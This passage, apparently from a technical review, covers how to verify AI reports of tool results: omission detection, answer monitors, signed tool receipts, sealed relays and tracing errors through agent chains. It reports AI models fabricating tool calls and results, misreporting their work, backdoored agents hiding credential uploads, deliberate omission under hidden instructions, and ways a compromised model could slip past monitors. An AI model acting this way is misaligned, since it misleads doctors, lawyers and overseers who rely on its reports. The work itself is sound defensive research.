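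Models have also invented tool results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, explains that when a request needed a tool the model didn't have, older models frequently wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result. Opus 4.6 avoided inventing things on only 26.0% of such requests, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. An application that keeps its own log would expose a fake result immediately, because the log would show that no tool had run.

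OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate for the Sol version as about 0.25%, or one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. That rate includes anything a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data without approval, so the rate for misreporting alone must be lower.

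Smyth and colleagues collected some related admissions. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. In an outside study of 20,574 coding sessions, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes (not of all sessions).

### Which errors would do most harm

These studies don't report separate rates for medicine, law or news, so a hospital or law firm would have to measure its assistant's error rate on its own records. The kind of error matters at least as much as the rate, because different fields catch mistakes in different ways.

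In medicine, the worst error is probably a believable value on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. Any doctor would query a potassium of 51, but not one of 5.1. Old data that looks current is nearly as dangerous, and a model can pass it on without inventing anything. If the laboratory system returned the patient's 4.4 from last week because this morning's sample was still being processed, and the model left out the date, the doctor would think the result was current. Gemini 2.5 Flash mishandled out-of-date or unavailable data in 18.6% of Sethi and colleagues' tests. Leaving out a warning, such as the note about spironolactone, could do as much damage as reporting a wrong number.

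A real case that doesn't support the argument is much harder for a lawyer to catch than an invented one, because looking it up confirms that it exists and is on the right subject. GPT-5.4's web citations followed this pattern, with 94% of the cited pages on topic but only 48% supporting the claim. If legal research tools behave similarly, someone has to read the cited passage before relying on it. An unfinished review could be even more expensive. A company buying another might ask an agent to read 400 contracts for clauses that let a customer leave after a sale. If the agent skips ten and reports that it read them all, the company has no reason to check those ten.

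In news, invented or misattributed quotations are the most serious errors, since they credit a real person with words they didn't say and can reach many readers before anyone corrects them. Outdated facts are also a problem, because an article that was accurate when written may name a minister who has since resigned. Alessa and colleagues' results suggest that slant, though less dramatic, is fairly common. An editor who compared a slanted summary with the original interview might find no single sentence to correct.

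## How can a checker find what a report left out?

A potassium report that leaves out the laboratory's note to stop spironolactone can mislead the doctor and still score perfectly on citation recall and citation precision.

To find the missing note, a checker has to start from the payload and decide which facts the report should have conveyed. Write I(u) = 1 if a fact u in the payload z is important, and C(u, y) = 1 if the report y covers it. The omissions are then

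O = {u ∈ z : I(u) = 1 and C(u, y) = 0}

For the potassium report, O contains only the note about spironolactone.

The checker also needs everything the model received. A report won't cite a document it leaves out, so a checker that fetches only the cited sources will never find what is missing.

### What physicians notice

For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the summarised notes.

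These counts cover only what physicians chose to comment on, so they aren't error rates. The tool also used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Physicians complained about this limit 27 times. Because of it, some of the missing information may never have reached the model, though the transplant assessment did.

TechTarget describes a more recent hospital study in which physicians noted omissions in 25% of AI summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Omissions were far more common than hallucinations, but only slightly more common than inaccuracies. The physicians thought 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm. Typical omissions included discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, so a checker that flagged every missing detail would waste a lot of time.

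Physicians also miss omissions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to highlight important content that summaries had left out. Working alone, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. When software also flagged likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. Kahl and colleagues' count of 46 is therefore probably too low.

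### Deciding which facts matter

Models agree little on which details are important unless someone defines importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details.

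Such a rubric can also be used outside medicine. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, lists kinds of information an agent may have but fail to pass on. These include rules that limit what the customer can do, consequences such as the size of a refund, and useful records the agent could have looked up. A hospital could similarly decide that a report must include any instruction to stop a drug.

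### Asking a model what is missing

The simplest check is to give a second model the source and the report and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was complete and the other had a single error. They tried eight versions of the check, which differed in what the model had to look for, how it answered and how many times they asked.

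When the error was an addition or alteration, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, it did so in 50–63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A real checker has a harder task because it doesn't have the complete note for comparison. The versions that flagged the most omissions caught 40–42% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

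*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness when it asked models to identify text that had been removed from a document. The task was harder when less text was missing, so a single dropped instruction may be especially hard to find. A likely explanation is that a model's attention mechanism can't focus on a gap as it can on an added sentence. Models did much better when placeholders marked the gaps, but a checker can't insert placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

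Fox and colleagues had more success with a list of facts to check. Their software extracts about 38 facts from the transcript of a consultation, without using the note, and grades the importance of each. It then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical one is missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A model given enough room to reason and a single prompt to follow much the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

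Both methods did better on critical omissions, with the software catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 notes each lack one critical fact. At these rates, the software would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag 24 complete notes. The single prompt would catch about 59 and wrongly flag 56. The software's flags identify the missing fact, while the prompt gives only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note.

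Flagging a note when any critical fact is missing catches far more omissions than averaging coverage across all the facts. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller test at the same false alarm rate, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%.

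Neither method works well when a note states a fact twice and loses only one of the statements. The single prompt caught four of 57 such cases and the software caught none. These cases are arguably less serious, since a reader can still find the fact in the note. A bigger practical problem is that the prompt's cutoff didn't work for notes from commercial products, so a hospital would have to set its own. The cutoff would have flagged about 44% of the commercial notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error.

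### Learning importance from old summaries

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) learn from what clinicians have included in past summaries instead of writing a rubric. They split the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions into 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini then labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary of the stay stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out.

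These labels trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include. For a new admission, the model ranks every sentence in the notes by importance, using both its wording and its context. The system keeps the top 100 sentences, and a language model checks each one against the AI-written summary. Any sentence that the summary doesn't cover becomes a candidate omission. If y is the summary and z the patient's notes, the candidates are

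O(y) = Top100(z) ∩ {u ∈ z : coverage(u, y) = 0}

In the potassium example, the system could discover that the report left out the laboratory's note only if the note ranked in the top 100. That is certain when the payload has three items, but a long hospital stay could produce enough items to push the note below the cutoff.

Checking one summary took 17.7–19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper than asking a language model to judge the importance of every sentence. The cost stays fairly stable because the paid model checks only 100 sentences, however long the record is.

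To test the results, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates and another ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. They didn't know which system had produced which list.

| Result of the review | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
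| Average per summary | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Candidates confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Average per summary | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Top candidate confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

The two systems did about equally well on their first choice, and OmitEHR's advantage came from candidates further down the list. When clinicians rejected an OmitEHR candidate, it was usually because it wasn't important enough, so judging importance is still the harder half of the problem.

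The review shows how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions the system missed. On a larger test set, the top 100 sentences contained only about 52% of those labelled important, and the system never checks the rest. The clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation beside each candidate, and the lists included no decoys to show how readily they said yes. The comparison between the systems is therefore more reliable than the figure of 5.6. If clinicians habitually left something out of old summaries, a model that learns from those summaries may learn that it doesn't matter.

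### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the unchanged summary becomes less likely. The summary's likelihood should drop if it mentions the fact and change little if it doesn't. This method doesn't require searching the summary for the fact.

A language model supplies the likelihoods. It reads the source and assigns a probability to each token of the summary in turn. For a summary y with T tokens, the average log-likelihood is

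ℓ(y | z) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If z′ is the source with one fact changed, the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(y | z) − ℓ(y | z′)

A small or negative Δ suggests an omission. To test the potassium report, we could change "stop spironolactone" to "continue spironolactone" in a copy of the payload. In an invented example, the average log-likelihood of a report that includes the note falls from −1.20 to −1.45, while that of a report without it falls from −1.10 to −1.11. Δ is 0.25 for the first report and 0.01 for the second, so the second is more likely to have left the note out.

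The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included a chosen fact and an edited version that omitted it. They measured AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen summary with the omission a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.764–0.825 across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, averaged over up to three replacements for each fact. The best method that only compared the summary with the fact scored 0.640.

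When the researchers used replacements meant for a different example, AUROC fell to 0.533–0.553, so the method was responding to the chosen fact and not to just any edit. But it also responded to harmless rewording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, AUROC was only 0.591–0.624. The fairer comparison is with the unadjusted scores for a single replacement, which were 0.713–0.779, but most of the advantage over chance still disappeared.

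An automated check also found construction defects in 12 of the test set's 80 pairs, although removing those pairs hardly changed the main result. In several of the paper's examples, the "omission" is a vaguer phrase, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". A missing instruction to stop a drug might be easier or harder to detect than a change like that.

COVERAGE-TRACE also needs someone to choose the fact in advance. A checker could run it on the list of important sentences that a system like OmitEHR produces, but it couldn't replace such a system. Its AUROC is about 0.6, so it would add only weak evidence about each sentence.

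### When the omission is deliberate

Neither OmitEHR nor COVERAGE-TRACE has been tested with a compromised model. Lin and colleagues checked summaries from an ordinary model, and Karkehabadi and colleagues created omissions by editing text.

However, it is easy to instruct a model to leave information out. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping assistant had hidden instructions to promote certain books and never disclose that they were sponsored. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's written reasoning on sensitive topics sometimes contained information that its final answers left out. Comparing the reasoning with the answer can recover some of the missing information, but only if the user can read the reasoning and it contains that information.

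The checks used for accidental omissions also apply to deliberate ones, but their measured success rates may not. Accidental omissions are often minor details, while an attacker would choose a fact because its absence changes what the reader does. That fact could be easier to catch if clinicians nearly always include it, as they do a drug allergy, but harder if it matters to only one patient and ranks low on a list learned from thousands of others.

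Bedi and colleagues set their system's thresholds to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it would miss on average no more than 15% of a document's important omissions. The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the ones used to set the thresholds, and a model altered to drop particular facts breaks that assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it can hold even when the system misses the one omission that matters. On long documents, the system flagged 62–72% of the source sentences for review, yet still missed at least one omission in 56–94% of those documents.

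The most useful protection is probably to decide what matters before anyone reads the report. OmitEHR ranks sentences using only the patient's notes, and Fox and colleagues' software lists facts using only the transcript. A compromised model that writes the report can't change either list if a separate model makes the list from the application's saved copy of the source. The compromised model still writes the text that the coverage check examines, though, and no one seems to have measured how well that check works on text meant to mislead it.

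A tester can also add to a test payload a fact that the report clearly should mention, such as an instruction to stop a drug. The tester then doesn't have to judge whether an omitted fact was important. Repeating this with many payloads would show how often the model drops such instructions, though a backdoor could stay dormant throughout.

A checker would struggle to recognise one dropped instruction in an ordinary report as deliberate. In Lin and colleagues' review, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the model that wrote them.

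## How are reports of tool results checked?

A laboratory system usually replies with named fields, not prose. The potassium payload might have separate fields for the value, the sample time, the flag and the note. If the model's report also has a field for the value, a program can compare the two:

y_value = z_value

Checking a model's report of a tool result requires only a copy of the payload that the application itself saved. Like checking a quotation's position in a source, it doesn't require a second model.

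Even when the report is prose, code can search the tool results for the numbers in it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) did this for agents that ran a chemistry simulator to answer multiple-choice questions. For each numeric question, software recorded whether the agent had computed the right value, whether that value appeared in a tool result the agent received, and whether the agent gave it as the answer. This separates agents that never saw the right value from agents that saw it and answered something else. Number formats complicate the search. One run had the same pH as 2.751 in one file and 2.75065 in another, so a search for the exact digits would miss the match.

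Searching an answer for numbers can also expose an agent that never used its tool. The agent in *Grid-Mind* (2026) assesses new connections to an electricity grid, and dedicated solvers do all the calculations. When asked about the capacity at one point on the grid, the model DeepSeek-R1 skipped the solver and answered "approximately 127 MW", but the verified limit was 3.9 MW. The system now checks the numbers in answers written without a tool call.

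### Agents with broken tools

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon tested this kind of check on agents whose tools they had deliberately broken. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of its 30 tasks takes several steps, has a known answer, and offers an alternative if one tool fails. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as timeouts, refused permissions and incomplete data, and collected 2,100 faulty runs from four agents. They graded each final answer as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

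| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. So a model that is good at a task may still be bad at reporting failure. None of the four models is among today's strongest, which might do better.

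The kind of fault affected fabrication more than the model did. Fabrication was most common when data was incomplete (38.3% of runs), compared with 15.3% when the system refused permission and 6.1% when a database was locked. The true rate for incomplete data is probably higher, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

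In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool stated that the data was unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid and builds its answer on it. In 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once.

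Sethi and colleagues found no fabrication when a tool reported an error, but these agents fabricated in 13–15% of runs after a refused permission or a failed login. One likely reason is that the RetryRealistic tasks continue after the failure. An agent that can't open one file may look for the figures elsewhere and put together a wrong answer from what it finds.

### A four-stage answer check

To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines ordinary code with a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews each of the agent's steps and may send it a correction. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in four stages:

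1. **Values present.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a total, average or count, code calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs. This happens before the values-present stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
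4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The researchers use code for most of the checking because a model judged the answers badly. In an early version, they asked a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift stage, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The full monitor's results reflect both the step-by-step supervision and the final check, so we can't tell how much the final check achieved by itself. The supervision also required many extra model calls, an average of 6.4 per run.

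The monitor sometimes rejected correct answers because its recomputation stage misinterpreted the task, for example when the task required a converted total. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but also gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers. A much simpler measure, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value, cut fabrication to 13.7% with almost no loss of correct answers.

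All four agents were ordinary models, and parts of the check would be weak against a compromised one. The values-present stage needs only one match, so it would accept "potassium was 6.1 this morning, but 5.1 on a repeat sample" because the payload contains 6.1. Restatement depends on the agent's cooperation. After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once but doesn't have to. If someone suspects the model is compromised, the application should hold back a rejected answer until a person has looked at it.

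### The missing $16,750

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the answer left out $16,750, or 34% of the revenue.

Write R for all the rows in the table and R′ for the rows the agent received. The recomputation stage can calculate only

Σ (r ∈ R′) = $32,000

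but the user wanted

Σ (r ∈ R) = $48,750

All four stages could miss this error. Recomputation confirms the agent's total, so the values-present stage should accept it. Restatement doesn't apply because the answer already contains a number. The drift stage compares a question about total revenue with an answer about total revenue, and its instructions describe the numbers as already verified.

The overall results fit this explanation. On incomplete data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift stage, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. In 224 of the 324 monitored runs on incomplete data, the monitor never acted because no error had triggered it. The instruction not to invent values didn't help either, which makes sense because the agent had no indication that anything was missing.

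The application could catch the error by counting the table's rows with a separate query. If the table has twice as many rows as the agent received, the total can't be trusted. The archive tool that reported 20 documents out of 4,772 needed the same kind of separate count.

A model can cause the same error by requesting revenue for only half the year, so the check should also compare the query with the user's question.

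### Signed records of tool calls

These checks all depend on a reliable record of what the tools returned. A tool receipt is a record of a tool call, signed with a key the model never sees. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a system called NabaOS around them. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, writes a receipt for each one. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the result, the number of results, and selected facts such as names or prices. The signature is

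signature = HMAC(key, id ‖ tool ‖ hash(input) ‖ hash(output) ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code from a message and a secret key, and ‖ means joining the pieces. A model without the key can't produce a valid signature for a call that never happened.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula for the signature includes neither that number nor the selected facts. The signature does cover a hash of the saved result, so a careful verifier should work out the number and the facts again from that result.

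To match claims with receipts, NabaOS instructs the model to label each claim by where it came from and to cite a receipt. The verifier then treats each type of claim differently:

- For a claim taken directly from a tool, it compares the facts and counts with the receipt.
- For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the number of results was zero.
- For an inference, it checks that the facts behind it are in the receipt.
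- For a claim from an outside source, it checks that the agent actually fetched that source.
- If a claim has no evidence, it flags the claim.

A report of 5.1 that cites the laboratory's receipt would fail the check because the receipt contains 6.1. A report of an invented repeat sample would also fail because no receipt exists for it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error.

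| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The paper's overall detection rate of 91% doesn't match this table, where the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87.2%. Errors that real models make may also be harder to catch than inserted ones.

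Most of the missed counts probably come from errors in extracting numbers from prose, since a program that compares 3 with 5 will always detect the difference. Basu reports this extraction problem in Chinese, which groups large numbers by ten thousands. A report with a separate field for each number would avoid the problem.

Models followed the labelling instruction 85–92% of the time. If the labels are missing, NabaOS treats the whole reply as unsupported. Even when a model labels its claims dishonestly, NabaOS can catch invented tool calls, wrong counts and false claims of finding nothing, but it relies partly on honest labels to detect an inference presented as fact.

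Where the key is kept also matters. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps it in a separate program between the agent and its tools, so that tampered code in the agent can't sign false receipts. The protection is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach a tool. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, the documentation for an agent runtime that uses Basu's idea, describes a key that exists only in memory and changes at every restart. A hospital using that design couldn't verify last month's receipts, and an outside auditor couldn't verify any receipts.

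### What a valid receipt leaves open

A valid receipt shows that the runtime recorded a particular result for a particular call, but the result may be false. If a delayed blood sample produced a false reading of 6.1, the receipt for 6.1 would still be valid.

A genuine receipt doesn't show that the model summarised the result honestly either. The model could cite one and still write "only a touch high", and Basu acknowledges that a misleading paraphrase may pass the check. A report that omits the note about spironolactone could also pass, as it could with any claim-by-claim check.

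*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) shows the same limit in an experiment on agents that pass lists of requirements to one another. Signature checks caught all 171 lists that the researchers changed after signing, but passed all 129 lists with an error introduced before signing. Switching to a different signature method, with a separate key for each agent, did not change any of the results.

Receipts are more useful for finding actions that a report doesn't mention. The backdoored agents that uploaded login credentials left the upload out of their replies, but a complete set of receipts would have included it. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct output can't by itself show how an agent produced it.

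Maxwell also checks claims in the other direction, looking for actions that a reply describes but no successful call supports. A small language model picks out statements such as "I've updated the record", and code looks for a matching receipt. On 60 replies from agents with working and broken tools, the system caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 good replies. If only 50 of 1,000 replies contained a false claim, those rates would produce about 48 correct flags and 363 false alarms:

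48 / (48 + 363) ≈ 0.12

Fewer than one flag in eight would then be right. The test was small, so the real false-alarm rate could be quite different, and a hospital would need to measure it before asking staff to review every flag.

### Showing values directly

Another approach gives the model less opportunity to change the data. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) puts the check in the software that displays the answer. The tool gives each value an identifier, and the model attaches that identifier when it writes the number. The display software looks up the original value and marks the number as verified only if the two match. If the model omits the identifier, the number appears without a mark. The software ignores any ticks in the model's text, so the model can't fake the mark by typing one.

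The application must decide how close a match has to be. In Solatorio's example, a World Bank tool returned 5.69201612823412% for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, and the model wrote 5.69%. The software flagged the number because the rule required an exact match. A looser rule accepts rounding to d decimal places:

round_d(written value) = round_d(tool's value)

Rounding potassium values to d decimal places before comparing them would be dangerous if d were 0. The check would mark a reported 5.6 as verified when the true result was 6.1, because both round to 6, even though the guideline classes 5.6 as mild hyperkalemia and 6.1 as moderate. Reported laboratory values should match the tool results exactly.

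The mark covers only the number, so a report that dates the 6.1 to the last admission would also get one. Solatorio supports the design with proofs and a working example but hasn't measured how well it works with real users, who might not notice a missing mark.

A stricter design would have the model write a reference to the laboratory value and let the software fill in the 6.1. SymGen, an earlier method that Solatorio discusses, also has models place references to the data in their text. The model could still type a number instead, so the software would have to reject typed numbers wherever it expects a reference. The model could also choose the wrong reference.

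The simplest protection is to show the doctor the laboratory's result next to the model's summary. The doctor would then see 6.1, the high flag and the note about spironolactone, whatever the model wrote. This is the only method in this section that deals with alteration, omission and slant together. The display should also show the patient's name and the sample time, in case the model requested the wrong record.

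This works well for a result with a few fields, as long as the doctor reads it. It wouldn't work for the chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters.

### Protecting answers that pass through a relay

When the application runs the laboratory tool itself, it gets the result before any relay does, so it can show the doctor 6.1 even if the relay changes the copy it passes to the model. Protecting the model's own text is harder. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, notes that a recipient currently has no way to establish which model wrote a response.

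One solution is for the model provider to sign its responses. A signature over the exact text would fail too often, because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing. Luo, Zhang and colleagues therefore sign a standardised version of the tool calls and the reason the model stopped (*Rewriting the Response Path*, 2026). Their system rejected all 411 altered coding responses in one test and accepted all 694 genuine responses in another. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical response time of 17.8 seconds. However, they tested only simple reformatting, and some relays change responses in more complicated ways.

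The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a relay could change "potassium was 6.1" to "potassium was 5.1" without invalidating it. Luo and colleagues offer an optional encryption layer that should prevent such edits, since it is designed to detect any change to the message. Alternatively, the application could require the model to submit its report as a tool call, with a field for each value, so the signature would cover it.

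Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signing the whole response together with the request that produced it. If a response arrives in pieces, each new hash includes the previous one:

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the hash of piece i and its position. Removing, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. A trusted relay that needs to edit the response must sign a record of the edit. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the model had no hidden instructions, or that particular weights produced it. A user therefore can't determine from the signature whether the model is compromised.

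Both schemes work only if providers cooperate. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, avoid that requirement by sealing the relay. The part of the relay that handles messages runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the relay's operator can't read or change. The hardware produces a signed hash of the code running there, and the user's software sends nothing until it has confirmed that the hash matches audited code. The sealed relay blocked all four types of attack the researchers tried, including altered tool calls and stolen credentials, and added about 6 milliseconds per request.

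Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound and that the provider and model are honest. The hardware isn't always sound, because other researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its side effects. If the provider or model is dishonest, the sealed relay will deliver a false report unchanged.

Some companies already sell similar services, but users need to know who verifies the evidence. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes model providers that run in sealed hardware and sign their responses. The relay can check the signature for the user, but a user who distrusts the relay would need to check it independently. Phala, which offers a sealed relay with signed receipts, warns that an event in a receipt is only the relay's assertion until the user verifies the evidence behind it.

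The table lists what a user has to trust for each method, and what happens if the model is uncooperative.

| Method | What the user must trust | If the model doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing values or recomputing totals | The tool and the application's saved copy | Still catches wrong values, but not data missing from the payload |
| Asking the agent to restate or revise | The model | Fails unless the application holds back the answer |
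| Tool receipts | The runtime and whoever controls its key | Still catches invented calls and wrong counts, but may miss mislabelled inferences |
| Verified marks on numbers | The tool and the display software | The number appears without a mark |
| Showing the result directly | The tool and the application | Still works if the doctor reads the result |
| Signed responses | The signer and the source of its public key | The signature is valid even if the report is false |
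| Sealed relay | The hardware, the audited code and the provider | The relay delivers the false report unchanged |

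## Which agent in a chain introduced the error?

A hospital's AI assistant might divide the doctor's question about potassium among three agents. A searcher reads and reports the laboratory's result, a researcher writes notes from that report, and an orchestrator uses the notes to answer the doctor. An accurate agent can therefore pass on an error it had no way to detect. If the answer is wrong, the hospital needs to know which agent to repair.

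### One compromised agent out of three

Suppose only the searcher is compromised. The laboratory's payload, z, gives a potassium of 6.1. The searcher reports 5.1 (y₁), the researcher copies 5.1 into its notes (y₂), and the orchestrator tells the doctor 5.1 (y₃).

| Text being checked | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher's report (5.1) | Laboratory's payload (6.1) | Fails |
| Researcher's notes (5.1) | Searcher's report (5.1) | Passes |
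| Orchestrator's answer (5.1) | Researcher's notes (5.1) | Passes |
| Orchestrator's answer (5.1) | Laboratory's payload (6.1) | Fails |

With φ as the entailment test, this is

φ(z, y₁) = 0, φ(y₁, y₂) = 1, φ(y₂, y₃) = 1, φ(z, y₃) = 0

Comparing the answer with the payload shows that there is an error, and the three local checks show where it was introduced. If nobody had saved the payload, the trace would stop at the searcher's report and show two accurate agents and no error.

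If the payload z entails y₁, y₁ entails y₂ and y₂ entails the final answer y₃, then z entails y₃. So with a perfect verifier, at least one local check must fail whenever the final answer fails against the payload. Real verifiers are more lenient, so small shifts can add up. For example, "6.1, flagged high" could become "above the normal range", then "slightly raised", then "not urgent". A lenient verifier might pass each step even though the payload doesn't support "not urgent", so it is worth running both the local checks and the comparison with the payload.

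### Do later agents correct what they receive?

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested a similar chain with questions about short fictional passages. An attacking agent tried to argue a worker agent out of the right answer. The worker then reported to an aggregator, which saw neither the attack nor the passage. In 751 of the 757 trials where the attack fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error. The five aggregators included strong models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When they had the passage, they made no errors in 780 trials.

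The aggregators had no other information, so it isn't surprising that they repeated what the worker reported. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 could either search a set of files itself or delegate the search to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The files included forged records that lacked a reference line found on every genuine one. Opus accepted the false claim in one of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when Haiku read them.

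Haiku's reports mentioned the forgery's suspicious origin in only 96 of the 180 runs. Opus accepted the false claim in 22% of those 96 runs and in 64% of the other 84. This suggests that leaving out the warning contributed to Opus's errors, but the researchers didn't control which reports included it. With a different forgery, leaving out the warning made no clear difference.

Later agents can partly correct a distortion if they have their own evidence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026), three agents judged in turn whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. All three read the same official evidence, but only the first also read ten slanted social media comments. The comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, less than half the first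 agent's shift.

The rest of the influence passed mostly through the agents' written reasons. When each agent passed on only its numerical judgment and confidence, the average drift in the later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons restated a claim from the comments, so someone reading the transcript would rarely see what had influenced that agent. The test used 2025 models and asked for opinions, which have no single right answer. An agent with its own copy of the laboratory's payload should more easily notice a discrepancy such as 5.1 versus 6.1.

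### Checking an agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find the responsible agent in research systems that write long, cited reports. They expect each agent to stay faithful to what it received and to carry the citations forward. For each sentence an agent writes, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, works through five steps with the help of ordinary code:

1. **Find support.** The judge copies every passage from the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
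2. **Find the inputs' citations.** The judge identifies which citations belong to each passage.
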